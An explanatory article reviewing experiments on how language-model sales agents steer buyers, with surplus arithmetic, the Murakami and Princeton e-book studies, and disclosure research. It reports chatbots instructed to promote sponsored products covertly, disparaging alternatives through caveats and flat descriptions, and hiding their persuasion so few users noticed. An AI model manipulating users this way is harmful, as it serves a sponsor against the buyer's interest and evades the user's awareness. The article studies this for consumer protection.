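# Measured effects of language-model sales agents on what human buyers choose and pay

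## What a language-model sales agent does and how a buyer's loss is measured

A language-model sales agent is a program that talks with customers on behalf of a seller or platform to recommend products, persuade them to buy, or bargain over the price. It runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has learned from vast amounts of text to reply fluently to almost anything a person types. Unlike the ranked search results, advertisements and "frequently bought together" boxes that online shops already had, an agent can ask a customer questions and respond to her objections within seconds. Businesses from Amazon to individual car dealers now use these agents, and researchers have started to measure how they affect which products people choose, whether they buy at all and what they pay, and whether buyers notice the influence.

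*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) sketches a typical exchange. A customer asks for a leather bag. The assistant agrees that leather bags are great and mentions some fabric ones that are slightly more expensive but stylish and sustainable. She is willing to look, so it asks about colours and whether she carries a laptop. She does, and it suggests a matching laptop sleeve, which many customers buy with the bag. When she declines, the assistant brings up good reviews and a limited-time offer. She still hesitates, so it adds a 10% discount on the pair, and she buys both.

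With the fabric bag, the assistant raised what the customer spent on something she was going to buy anyway. It also sold her a sleeve that she had not planned to buy and had already turned down. The conversation is fictitious, but experiments with real participants have shown that this kind of steering (moving a buyer towards a product the seller or sponsor prefers, whether or not it suits her best) changes choices. We can't tell from the transcript alone whether the customer ended up worse off. She may have carried an unprotected laptop around for years and be glad of the sleeve.

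### Whom the agent works for

The most familiar language-model sales agent is a shop's own assistant. Amazon introduced one called Rufus in early 2024, and 300 million customers used it in 2025, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant is gaining traction* (2026). In May 2026 Amazon replaced it with Alexa for Shopping. Customers had to click an icon to reach Rufus, but the new assistant's answers appear by default in the search bar, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the shopping search bar in AI push*. Such an assistant works for the shop. A shop that sells competing brands may not care much which blender a customer buys, but the brands do, and Amazon has sold them "sponsored prompts", suggested questions that lead a shopper into a chat about the brand.

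A general chatbot that takes money to promote products is a different setting, because people consult it about everything and may not think of it as a shop. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the ads are labelled and separate from the answer, and that they do not influence it. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an ad opens a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) relays OpenAI's example of a shopper who sees an ad for a dining table and wants to know whether it will fit the room, how many people it seats and how to look after the finish.

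The sponsored agent works for the advertiser, which chooses the material the agent answers from, such as a product feed or a help centre, as AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* explains. OpenAI says ChatGPT's ordinary answers remain independent of advertisers. How well users can tell the two apart depends on sponsorship disclosure, meaning whether and how plainly buyers learn that an agent is promoting certain products. AdExchanger's *So Begins ChatGPT’s Endless Ad Iterations; YouTube Affiliates With AliExpress* traces how ChatGPT's ads went from shaded boxes to plain text that looks much more like a normal reply. In some experiments, unlike in the arrangement OpenAI describes, the recommendation itself favours a sponsor.

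The third setting is bargaining, where the agent negotiates the price with the customer on behalf of the business that deploys it. The two sides' interests in the price are directly opposed. The buyer's reservation price is the most they would pay, and the seller's is the least it would accept. Any dollar the agent gains between those two prices is a dollar the buyer loses. The business may also refuse to honor its agent's offer. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a car dealer's chatbot made a customer a buy-back offer, which the dealer withdrew as too good.

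Software can also haggle for the buyer. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes an assistant that offered to phone the columnist's internet provider and push for a lower bill. Such an assistant is not a sales agent, but advertising may blur the distinction. OpenAI now offers an always-on assistant that can make purchases for its user, and Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reports that the company may allow advertising in it.

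### Buyer surplus and three ways to lose it

Economists measure a buyer's gain from a purchase as buyer surplus, which is what the purchase is worth to the buyer, in money, minus the price they pay. A customer who pays $90 for a bag that is worth $120 to her has a surplus of $30.

For judging harm, a product's worth to a buyer is the value she gets from using it, as she would put it if she knew the relevant facts. Her reservation price, the most she would pay, is a poor measure of this because a good sales talk can raise it for the moment without changing how useful a bag will be over the next five years. If the inflated price counted as value, a persuasive enough agent could never harm anyone. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a simulation of competing sellers on a platform, measures value after the purchase, defining surplus as realised quality minus realised price.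 This is easy in a simulation because every product has a quality number. Much of the difficulty in measuring harm to human buyers comes from the lack of such a number for real products.

A buyer can lose surplus by paying more for the same product. If the $90 bag costs her $100 after the chat, she loses $10. She can also lose by buying a product that suits her less well. If she pays the same $90 for a bag worth $105 to her instead of one worth $120, she loses $15. And she can lose by buying something she would not otherwise have bought, if it is worth less to her than its price. If it is worth more, she gains. A sleeve worth $60 to her and priced at $50 gives her a $10 gain that she would have missed without the agent.

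These can mix within one purchase. Put invented prices on the conversation above:

- Without the agent, the customer buys the leather bag, worth $120 to her, for $90. Her surplus is $30.
- With the agent, she buys the fabric bag, worth $125 to her, for $110. Her surplus is $15.

The fabric bag is worth $5 more to her than the other bag, but she paid $20 more for it. The change in her surplus is the change in value minus the change in price, 5 − 20, a loss of $15. The shop took in $20 more. She may well be more satisfied than she would have been with the other bag, since she owns a nicer one, paid less than it is worth to her, and had pleasant help choosing it, and nothing in her experience shows her the $15 loss.

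She also pays $50 for the sleeve, which is worth $40 to her, so she loses another $10. Her surplus for the whole visit is $5 instead of $30, a loss of five-sixths, while the shop's revenue has risen from $90 to $160.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical model of a platform with an AI assistant, shows formally that price comparisons do not determine consumer welfare, because the assistant also changes which products people buy. In the model, the assistant raises total consumer surplus in every type of market outcome under one product assortment but can lower it under another. The paper also distinguishes this total from the gains and losses of particular types of consumer, because some can lose even when the total rises.

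"Welfare" can also mislead because economists often use it for the sum of everyone's gains, as the simulation paper does when it adds consumer surplus, platform revenue and seller profits. A higher price cancels out of that sum because the extra money only moves from the buyer to the other parties. If the two bags cost the shop the same to supply, total welfare rises by $5 when the customer switches to the fabric one, even though she is $15 worse off.

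A buyer can lose money to an honest pitch or be tricked into a purchase that serves her well, so her change in surplus does not by itself show whether the agent did anything wrong. Persuasion is legitimate when it gives her true and relevant reasons, is open about whose interest it serves, and leaves her able to weigh those reasons and refuse. It becomes manipulation when it bypasses her judgement, through a false claim, an invented deadline, a concealed sponsor, or true facts picked to keep her from considering the better option. In the bag conversation, the agent can legitimately call the bag "sustainable" if it is, but "limited-time offer" is manipulation if the offer never ends. A rough test is whether the move would still work if she could read the agent's instructions. An agent can fail this test without lying. Werner and colleagues told the assistant in their experiment not to lie,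 but also to steer people without their noticing.

### What choices, sales and returns reveal

Researchers can rarely observe surplus, so they measure what they can observe instead. These measures relate to surplus in different ways, and some hardly relate to it at all.

The product a buyer chooses shows whether the agent influenced her, but judging whether that influence was good for her requires knowing from another source what each product was worth to her. The simulation paper has these values and counts "quality inversions", sales in which the winning seller ranks in the bottom half for quality (fourth, fifth or sixth out of six). This count misses overpaying, and the paper uses surplus as its main outcome.

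Sales figures are the most common measure, usually as the conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy) or revenue per visitor (total sales divided by the number of visitors). Field trials have found that agents can raise sales in live shops. But a sale is counted the same way whether the agent answered a question the buyer needed answered or talked her into something she didn't need. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, a report of seven field experiments at a large cross-border retail platform, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that higher sales could reflect distorted choices instead of a gain to consumers. They describe an informational channel, such as better answers and translation, and a persuasive one, such as more polished or engaging text, but they cannot separate the two with their data.

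Price alone is a good measure of a buyer's loss only when the products being compared are identical, because the difference in what two buyers pay is then the difference in their surplus. When the products differ, surplus also depends on how much each product is worth to its buyer, which price doesn't measure.

Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year after each sale and found no deterioration, but returns reveal only some of a buyer's losses. The customer with the two purchases has no reason to return the fabric bag, which cost $110 and is worth $125 to her, so returns data don't show that she lost $15 compared with the purchase she would otherwise have made. Returning the sleeve would get her $50 back for something worth $40 to her, but she will do it only if repacking and posting cost her less than the $10 gain. Returns therefore reveal a bad purchase only when the item is worth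 less to the buyer than its price, and by more than the cost of sending it back. Fang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that costly returns can hide dissatisfaction.

Ratings can also miss a buyer's loss. Buyers tend to judge a product against what they expected, so ratings can reveal that an agent oversold it, but few buyers compare what they bought with something they didn't buy. Ratings also come only from people who choose to leave them. Surveys about the conversation measure surplus even less directly. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping experiment with books, asked participants afterward about ease of use, enjoyment, relevance and whether they felt in control. These are reasonable questions about a shopping tool, but a buyer left $15 worse off by a smooth conversation could answer all of them favorably.

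Asking about regret comes closer to measuring the loss, provided the buyer knows what she gave up. This customer would say yes if asked "Are you happy with your bag?", but her loss would show in her answer to "Would you swap it for the leather one and $20 back?" She should say yes to that too, because she would be giving up $5 of value for $20 in cash.

### What the buyer would have met instead

Every figure for a gain or loss compares the agent with something. The comparison condition is what buyers in a study met instead of the sales agent: no help, a search page, a neutral chatbot or a human seller. The $15 loss above assumed that the customer would otherwise have found the leather bag by herself. Keep her purchase of the fabric bag exactly as it was, with its surplus of $15, and change only the alternative (the numbers are again invented):

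| Comparison condition | What she would have done | Surplus there | Effect of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Given up and bought nothing | $0 | $15 gain |
| Human seller | Bought the same fabric bag for $115 | $10 | $5 gain |
| Search page | Bought the leather bag for $90 | $30 | $15 loss |
| Neutral chatbot | Found another bag, worth $125 to her, for $90 | $35 | $20 loss |

Nothing about the agent differs between the rows.

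In real sales data, a chatbot's measured effect depends on what it is compared with. In the main chatbot trial that Fang and colleagues report, customers who asked a question before buying got either the chatbot or an automatic notice that no customer service was available. Spending per customer was 16.3% higher with the chatbot. The researchers worried that the notice might have annoyed people into leaving, which would exaggerate the chatbot's effect, so they ran further comparisons. The chatbot did about as well as human staff. A chatbot with human staff stepping in when needed raised sales by 25% over no service and by 11.5% over human staff alone, though the 11.5% figure is statistically weak.

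The right comparison condition depends on the question. A shopper deciding whether to open the chat window needs a comparison with the search page. A regulator considering paid promotion inside chatbots needs a comparison with the same chatbot without the sponsor, because only that isolates the effect of the commercial instruction. A shop deciding whether to install an agent can compare it with no help, but this comparison is the most likely to make an agent look good for buyers, because the alternative is so poor. A trial's design can also prevent it from measuring some losses. Fang and colleagues kept prices the same in both groups, which made for a clean test of the chatbot but meant that the chatbot could not cause anyone in the trial to pay more for the same item.

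### Random assignment and the intention-to-treat effect

Even with a sensible comparison condition, the people in the two groups have to be alike. Amazon says that customers who use Rufus are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Modern Retail reports this figure without explaining how Amazon chose the customers it compared. Someone who opens a chat to ask whether a jacket is machine washable is already thinking about buying it, and might have bought it without the chat.

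In an invented example, 1,000 visitors see a chat button, another 1,000 do not, and the agent has no effect, so 50 people buy in each group. Of the visitors who see the button, 100 send the agent a message (call them engaged visitors), and 20 of them buy because they were already more interested in buying. Among the other 900, 30 buy. Engaged visitors are six times as likely to buy as the rest (20% against 3.3%), even though the agent caused none of the difference.

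With random assignment, a computer decides at random who gets the agent, so both groups have about the same proportions of keen and idle shoppers, and of rich and poor ones. Any later difference beyond what chance would produce therefore comes from the agent. In the chatbot trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 44,614 customers, two-thirds of them to the chatbot, and checked that the groups matched on traits such as age, past orders and past spending. All of these customers had already contacted the shop with a question, so the result may not hold for people who just browse.

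The coin toss decides only who is offered the agent, and people still choose whether to use it. If a researcher then drops the non-users from the offered group, that group is left with a larger share of keen shoppers than the other. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this problem by comparing everyone offered the agent with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. In the chat button example, each group has 50 buyers, so the measured effect is zero, which is correct.

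This safeguard dilutes the measured effect when only part of the treatment group receives the treatment. Fang and colleagues describe another experiment, which tested marketing messages sent to phones. These are one-way advertising, not a sales agent, but the same arithmetic applies. Only about 40% of customers in the treatment group received AI-written messages, and sales across the whole group rose by 1.6%, too little to distinguish from chance. If that 40% were a random subset, Fang and colleagues calculate, the effect on those who received the messages would be about 4% (1.6% divided by 0.4).

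Losses shrink in the same way. If one visitor in ten talks to the agent and each of them loses $15, the intention-to-treat effect on surplus is a loss of $1.50 per visitor. Dividing that $1.50 by the one-tenth of visitors who used the agent gives the original $15, as long as the button's presence did not affect the other visitors.

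## Testing whether the agent changes which product people choose

Random assignment can show that a sales agent raises sales, but a second random step is needed to show that it changes which product people choose. If a shop's agent keeps recommending a popular blender and the blender sells well, the agent may have persuaded people to buy it, or it may have recommended what they were going to buy anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers have a computer randomly pick the product that the agent promotes.

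A steering experiment then runs like this:

1. The researchers put together a set of similar products, and a computer picks one at random to promote.
2. They instruct the agent to favour that product, and people shop with the agent's help.
3. They count how often people choose the promoted product.
4. They compare that share with the share in a second group, who see the promoted product in an equally prominent place but get no sales talk about it.

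The promoted product is chosen at random, so on average it is no better or worse than the others. If the computer promotes one product in five, people who ignore the promotion will choose the promoted product about 20% of the time, and a clearly higher share means that the promotion worked. The second group is included because a product's position alone can increase its sales, which is why shops can charge brands for the top of the page. Only the difference between the groups measures the effect of the agent's words.

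### A choice between two novels

Werner and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in January 2024, when they knew of no other study of how language models influence consumers' preferences. They recruited 601 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and kept the 528 who passed their checks. Participants had ten minutes to chat with a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, which had similar prices and ratings on Amazon. To encourage them to pay attention, the researchers offered a chance of a bonus for answering questions about the books afterwards. After the chat, participants said which book they would want to purchase, but they didn't buy either one.

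The assistant had hidden instructions to promote *Norwegian Wood* to some participants and *Kafka on the Shore* to the rest. It was to play up the promoted book's strengths and play down its weaknesses, without lying. In one conversation, a participant said they mostly liked fantasy and crime. The assistant, which was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic story of love and loss, conceded that *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish rain from the sky, was closer to those tastes. A bookseller with no stake in the choice would probably have recommended *Kafka on the Shore* at that point, but the assistant asked whether the participant enjoyed venturing outside their usual genres. The participant said they did, and from then on the assistant presented *Norwegian Wood* as the book for someone with their "adventurous spirit".

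When the researchers reversed the direction of the steering, the share of participants choosing a given book changed by 36 percentage points, which they describe as 36% of participants switching. Participants also rated a book 19% more attractive when the assistant promoted it. A smaller preliminary run with 138 people and an open model, LLaMA 3.1, produced similar results.

The 36% measures the difference between two opposite pushes rather than between a push and honest advice. Suppose 68% of people choose *Norwegian Wood* when the assistant promotes it and 32% when it promotes the other book (invented figures, 36 points apart). If half would choose it after talking to a neutral assistant, each push shifts the share by 18 points. If 60% would, promoting *Norwegian Wood* shifts it by 8 points and promoting the other book shifts it by 28. The average is 18 either way. The researchers left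 out a neutral group because they expected its result to fall between the other two. It probably would, but without that group the study can't measure the effect of each push separately.

The experiment also gave people only two options and no way to decline both. The main evidence from a choice with more at stake and a real comparison condition is the 2026 study of book shopping by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University.

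### Five ways to shop for an e-book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two experiments with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each person picked one free book, to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 well-regarded titles with an average price of $7.40. A fifth of the books people saw were "sponsored", which meant that a computer had picked them at random, without payment from any publisher.

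The participants shopped in one of five ways:

- **Search with placement.** People typed queries into a search page that showed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones on top and nothing to mark them.
- **Chat with placement.** A chatbot answered requests by showing five books in a row that people could swipe through. The sponsored one came first, but all five had their ordinary catalogue descriptions.
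- **Chat with persuasion.** The chatbot wrote its own description of each book, under instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored one and never mention the sponsorship.
- **Labelled persuasion.** The chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants got a warning that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The chatbot had to persuade people without letting them notice.

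Each of the five groups had about 400 people. Those in the four chat groups were also randomly assigned to talk to one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. After choosing a book, participants answered a survey that asked whether they had noticed any bias, then decided whether to keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then debriefed them, explaining the purpose of the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and let them decide again.

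| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book over $1 | Change in keeping after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

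Putting sponsored books at the top of a search page had almost no effect. Shoppers chose one 22.4% of the time, which is not reliably above the 20% expected by chance. Moving the same kind of placement into a chat raised that share by 4.4 points, which could also be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade shoppers raised it by another 34.4 points, so persuasion changed whether roughly one in three shoppers chose a sponsored book.

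The chatbot format therefore does not itself steer people's choices. Real chatbot services can carry ads without arguing for the advertised products. If ChatGPT's ads stay out of its answers, as OpenAI promises, the 26.8% in the chat with placement is a closer guide to their effect than the 61.2%, although neither group saw an ad set apart from the answer.

All five models could steer people. With GPT-5.2 as the persuader, 47.6% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers found no significant differences between models and conclude that current models as a class can persuade people in this way. But only about 80 people talked to each model in each condition, so the figure for any one model could be off by ten points in either direction, and the study could easily have missed a real difference between models. The conclusion that all of them can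 persuade people has stronger support, since even the lowest rate under ordinary persuasion was more than twice what would be expected by chance.

The instructions were also blunter than many companies would be willing to write. They told the models to persuade "strongly" and not to worry about being explicit. In the two groups without labels, they added that participants had agreed to deception as part of the study. That statement was true and may have made the models more likely to comply, but a business could include it even if it were false.

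### Talking down the other books

To find out how the chatbots influenced people's choices, the Princeton team sorted the chatbots' sales talk into eleven tactics, six that promote a book and five that disparage it. Three other language models then marked which tactics appeared in the description of each book in 1,207 conversations. A tactic counted only if all three models marked it.

Under ordinary persuasion, the chatbot used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. It linked them to the shopper's stated tastes 65 points more often. It also made claims about their reception that nobody could check against the catalogue, such as that critics consider a book a must-read, 43 points more often. False praise was rare, with a difference of only 3 points, so a rule against provably false claims would not have prevented most of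 this persuasion.

The chatbot included caveats and warnings in its descriptions of non-sponsored books 55 percentage points more often than in those of sponsored books. A typical example from the team's coding guide is "it has its moments, but it's not for everyone". The chatbot also gave non-sponsored books perfunctory descriptions, which name a genre but give no reason to be interested, 42 points more often. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a non-sponsored one.

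The two ways of playing down the alternatives, caveats and flat descriptions, were the best predictors of a sponsored choice. Shoppers were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used caveats as one-sidedly as possible than when it treated all books alike. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 points for personalisation (here, tying a book to what the shopper had said about their tastes). Superlatives showed no link, but the chatbot used them for sponsored books nearly every time, which left almost no conversations without them for comparison.

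None of these figures measures a tactic's effect, because the researchers randomised the instructions but the chatbot chose its tactics in response to each conversation. Suppose a shopper asks for a slow Victorian romance, and the sponsored book happens to be one while the other four are thrillers. The chatbot can truthfully add the caveat that the thrillers may not be what she wants, and she takes the romance, as she would have done anyway. With enough conversations like hers, caveats would predict sponsored choices even if they never changed anyone's mind. If a chatbot instead uses many caveats mainly when a shopper is already leaning towards another book, the figure will understate their effect. To measure a tactic's effect, researchers would have to randomise the tactic itself, for instance by forbidding half of the chatbots to say anything against the other books.

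The concealed persuasion group comes closest to such a test. Its chatbots used the tactics less one-sidedly. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, the gap in caveats from 55 to 38, and the gap in personalisation from 65 to 33. The share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. The researchers describe the models as suppressing certain techniques to stay hidden, but the concealment instructions explicitly required part of this change by calling for descriptions of similar length for all the books. Descriptions of sponsored books were still longer, by an average of 29 words instead of 67. Because the instructions changed several things at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall in sponsored choices. The team's estimate that the measured tactics account for 57% of that fall relies on the same non-causal figures.

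Playing down the alternatives is also hard to police, because a flat description is not a lie and a shop has no duty to praise every book. The bias shows only when someone compares the descriptions side by side, and a shopper reading about five unfamiliar novels has little reason to do that.

### How many people noticed

Under ordinary persuasion, 22.3% of participants reported noticing any bias. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% did, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 11.7% on the search page. The search page result shows that roughly one person in nine will report bias when a page only puts certain books on top.

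The researchers asked people who noticed the persuasion which books the chatbot had favoured, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored (68.0% under concealed persuasion). Among people in the search group who reported bias, the figure was 24.4%, close to what guessing would produce. The researchers also combined noticing bias and identifying the sponsored books into one score for each group, counting everyone who noticed nothing as zero. That score was 17.9% for ordinary persuasion, 9.5% for concealed persuasion and 35.1% for labelled persuasion, compared with 2.9% for search and 3.6% for the chat with placement.

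Participants in Werner and colleagues' Murakami study noticed steering much more often than these figures show. About 61% said that the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of those identified the direction correctly. But steering was also much easier to notice in that study. The instructions told people in advance that the assistant acted for a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. There were only two books, and the researchers paid a bonus for identifying the steering correctly. The Princeton shoppers without a label had no warning, saw new books with each request and got no bonus for detecting steering. The Murakami study also had no neutral assistant for comparison, so we can't tell how many people would have said that a neutral one was trying to influence them.

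Even with all that help, 39% of the Murakami participants did not notice the steering. The assistant also shifted the choices of those who did notice, though perhaps a little less. Both studies asked about influence only after people had chosen, so some may have recognized it only when asked, too late to resist it.

People can overlook an advert even more easily when they aren't shopping. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked products into its replies while people used it for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Most people shown the adverts noticed the products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought a mention of Marvel in their story simply fitted the story. Some versions put a small "Sponsored" link under each reply that contained an advert. About half the people shown the link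 said they never noticed it, and only three or four clicked on it.

Participants rated replies with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than ordinary replies, but they trusted the chatbot less when the adverts were labelled. The experiment had only 179 people across six groups, and nobody chose a product, so it can't show whether the adverts affect sales. It does show why an advertiser might prefer to have its product mentioned within a helpful reply, and why the design of a label matters as much as its presence.

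### What the one-dollar test could have missed

The steering in the Princeton study was large and mostly went unnoticed, but it is much harder to say whether it left anyone worse off. The researchers rely on the choice between the book and $1. They argue that if the chatbot had only pressured people into books they didn't want, those people would have readily taken the money. Between 30% and 39% of people kept the book in every group, with no significant differences, and the persuasion groups were if anything slightly more likely to keep it. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people.

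The result does rule out some kinds of harm. If the chatbots had been selling people books they strongly disliked, the keep rate should have dropped visibly. But the test was not very sensitive, so its failure to find a difference is only weak evidence that there was none.

Compared with the search group, the persuasion group's keep rate was 4.6 points higher, but the 95% interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 4.7 points lower to 13.8 points higher. The chatbot changed the choices of only about 39 shoppers in 100, so if a 4.7-point drop fell entirely on them, their keep rate would have fallen by 12 points. The comparison with the chat with placement is cleaner, and the lower end of its interval is a drop of 1.8 points overall or, by the same reasoning, about 5 points among the people whose choice changed.

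The dollar is the bigger problem, because choosing between a book and $1 shows only whether the book is worth more or less than $1 to the shopper. A shopper might look at five books worth $1.80, $1.50, $1.20, $0.90 and $0.60 to her (invented values). Without the chatbot, she picks the first and keeps it. If the chatbot steers her to the second or third, she loses 30 or 60 cents in value, but she still keeps the book because it is worth more than $1 to her, so the test doesn't detect the loss. She would take the money only if the chatbot steered her to the fourth or fifth book.

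A shopper who values his favourite book at $0.90 will take the dollar whatever the chatbot does, so the test can't detect any loss in the value of the book he picked. More than 60% of participants in every group also preferred the dollar, and in a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash. Few people in this experiment, then, valued their book as much as someone who has just paid $7.40 for one, so a bad choice could not have reduced that value by much.

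Another weakness is that people decided whether to keep the book shortly after the sales talk. If the talk made the book seem more valuable than it was, that would also raise the keep rate, so a higher rate isn't clear evidence of a better match. Checking some months later whether people had read the book and liked it would have given better evidence. Participants did say how likely they were to read it within a month and how well they thought it suited them. Their answers hardly differed between groups, but they also gave these right after shopping. The chat groups rated the experience more highly than the search group did, but were no more confident in the book they had chosen.

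Choosing the sponsored book at random made the experiment a clean test of steering, but it also limited how much steering could harm shoppers. Every book in the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best of the decade, and the sponsored one was always among the five that best matched the request. Sponsored books cost no more than the others on average, and the shoppers weren't paying. Steering could still leave a shopper worse off, since her own favourite of the five is by definition better for her than a random pick.

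A real sponsor expects to earn back what it pays for promotion, and its product may have a higher price or profit margin. Suppose the sponsored product cost $5 more than the alternative and was worth no more to the buyer. If a chatbot moved 34.4% of shoppers to it, those shoppers would lose $5 each, which averages $1.72 across all shoppers. Nobody knows whether it would move that many, because the higher price would give people a reason to resist that they didn't have in the experiment. The loss could also be zero if sponsors mostly promoted good products that people had overlooked.

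The design also excluded two ways buyers can lose surplus. The books were free, so nobody could overpay, and everyone had to pick one, so nobody could be led into a purchase they would otherwise not have made. No group got a chatbot that argued for whichever book seemed to suit the shopper best, so the experiment couldn't measure what shoppers lost by getting sponsored advice instead of honest advice. That may be the loss that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a sponsored adviser.

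### What people did after the debriefing

After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* calls this drop modest, because most people who had kept their book before the reveal still kept it afterward.

The 5 points are a share of all participants, most of whom had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. The figure looks larger when only those who kept their book are counted. In the ordinary persuasion group, about 152 people had kept theirs, and 26 of them, roughly one in six, switched to the dollar after the debriefing (5 people switched the other way). The labelled and concealed groups were similar. On the search page, 10 out of about 133 switched to the dollar, or one in thirteen.

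One explanation for the drop is that people lowered their estimate of the book when they learned that the chatbot hadn't been recommending it on its merits. In that case the drop is a sign of real, if small, losses. Another is that people were angry about the manipulation and gave up a good book because of it, in which case the drop measures resentment and is weak evidence about the book. People may also have felt that the researchers expected them to reconsider, since the researchers revealed the manipulation and then asked the same question again.

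The results from the chat with placement suggest that correction does not fully explain the drop in keep rates. Its chatbot had not praised any books, so people had no sales talk to see through, but the keep rate still fell by 3.2 points. The keep rate fell by 2 points more in the persuasion groups, a difference that could be due to chance. One way to separate the explanations would be to check whether people gave up sponsored books more readily than other books.

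### Why the label did so little, and when disclosure might do more

Among shoppers who saw a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted books, 55.5% chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% of those who saw neither. The researchers had predicted a clear reduction, but the 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant.

The label may still have reduced the steering, since the interval around the difference runs from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. A 15.2-point reduction would be more than two-fifths of what persuasion added to placement. The comparison is also not randomized, because the team ran the unlabelled persuasion group in January 2026 and the labelled one in February. The team recruited both groups in the same way, so a serious distortion is unlikely. The label probably had a small effect or none, and it almost certainly left most of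 the steering in place.

The most likely reason is that the label was in the wrong place. It marked the sponsored book, while much of the steering may have happened in the descriptions of the other four. A shopper who saw "Sponsored" could discount the praise beside it, but she had no similar cue to discount the faint warnings about the other books, which were also part of the sales effort. The Princeton team offers a related explanation, that people saw the label as a fact about the product and didn't connect it to the advice they were getting. This would also fit the finding that only 39.9% of the labelled group reported any bias, although some of the others may not have considered disclosed promotion to be bias.

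The chatbot promoted sponsored books just as strongly with the sponsorship label as without it. It occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good.

Shoppers also couldn't do much with the warning, because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online, so the chatbot was almost their only source of information. Ignoring the label was also reasonable in this experiment, since sponsored books were as good as the rest on average. Where sponsored products are often worse, people may learn to take a label seriously, but they have no chance to learn this in a single session.

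Better evidence that disclosure works comes from politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people in the United Kingdom talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the disclosure differed. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. That kind of notice covers the whole conversation, including whatever the chatbot says against the alternatives, whereas a "Sponsored" label covers one item on a list. It also goes further than identity disclosure, which tells people only that they are talking to an AI. It is unclear whether it would work as well in a shop, because people may be readier to resist a campaign than a friendly adviser who is helping them find something to read. Another reason for doubt is that the Princeton shoppers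 also received a general warning, although a warning that a chatbot will promote some products is milder than one that it is trying to change your mind.

A warning about a chatbot's behaviour can also fail. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people talked about a personal dispute to a chatbot that was instructed to treat their conduct as justified. Some saw a banner warning them of this tendency. The banner changed what they thought of the chatbot, but not its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to reconcile. Being told you are right is pleasant, which may make it harder to discount than a stranger's political views. A shopping assistant that praises your taste while selling to you combines flattery with persuasion.

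Other remedies change the agent's text, so that the shopper has less to resist. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve language models that had instructions to recommend sponsored products. A user request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) for a table removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. The paper suggests regulation may be justified for those products. A table gives each product the same columns, which makes it hard to praise one at length and barely describe the others. This fits the weaker steering in the concealed persuasion group, where the descriptions were closer in length. But the experiment measured the models' recommendations and had no human buyers, and a seller who controls the agent could instruct it to refuse such requests.

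Labels may even work better on AI models than on people. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had five models choose between software tools from written listings, and in four of them a "Sponsored" label cut the share choosing the more heavily advertised tool by 26 to 34 points. The paper describes that part of the work as exploratory. The models also had no sales agent trying to persuade them, so the contrast with the 5.7 points among book shoppers may be due as much to that absence as to any difference between human and machine buyers.

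## Reading sales trials in live online shops

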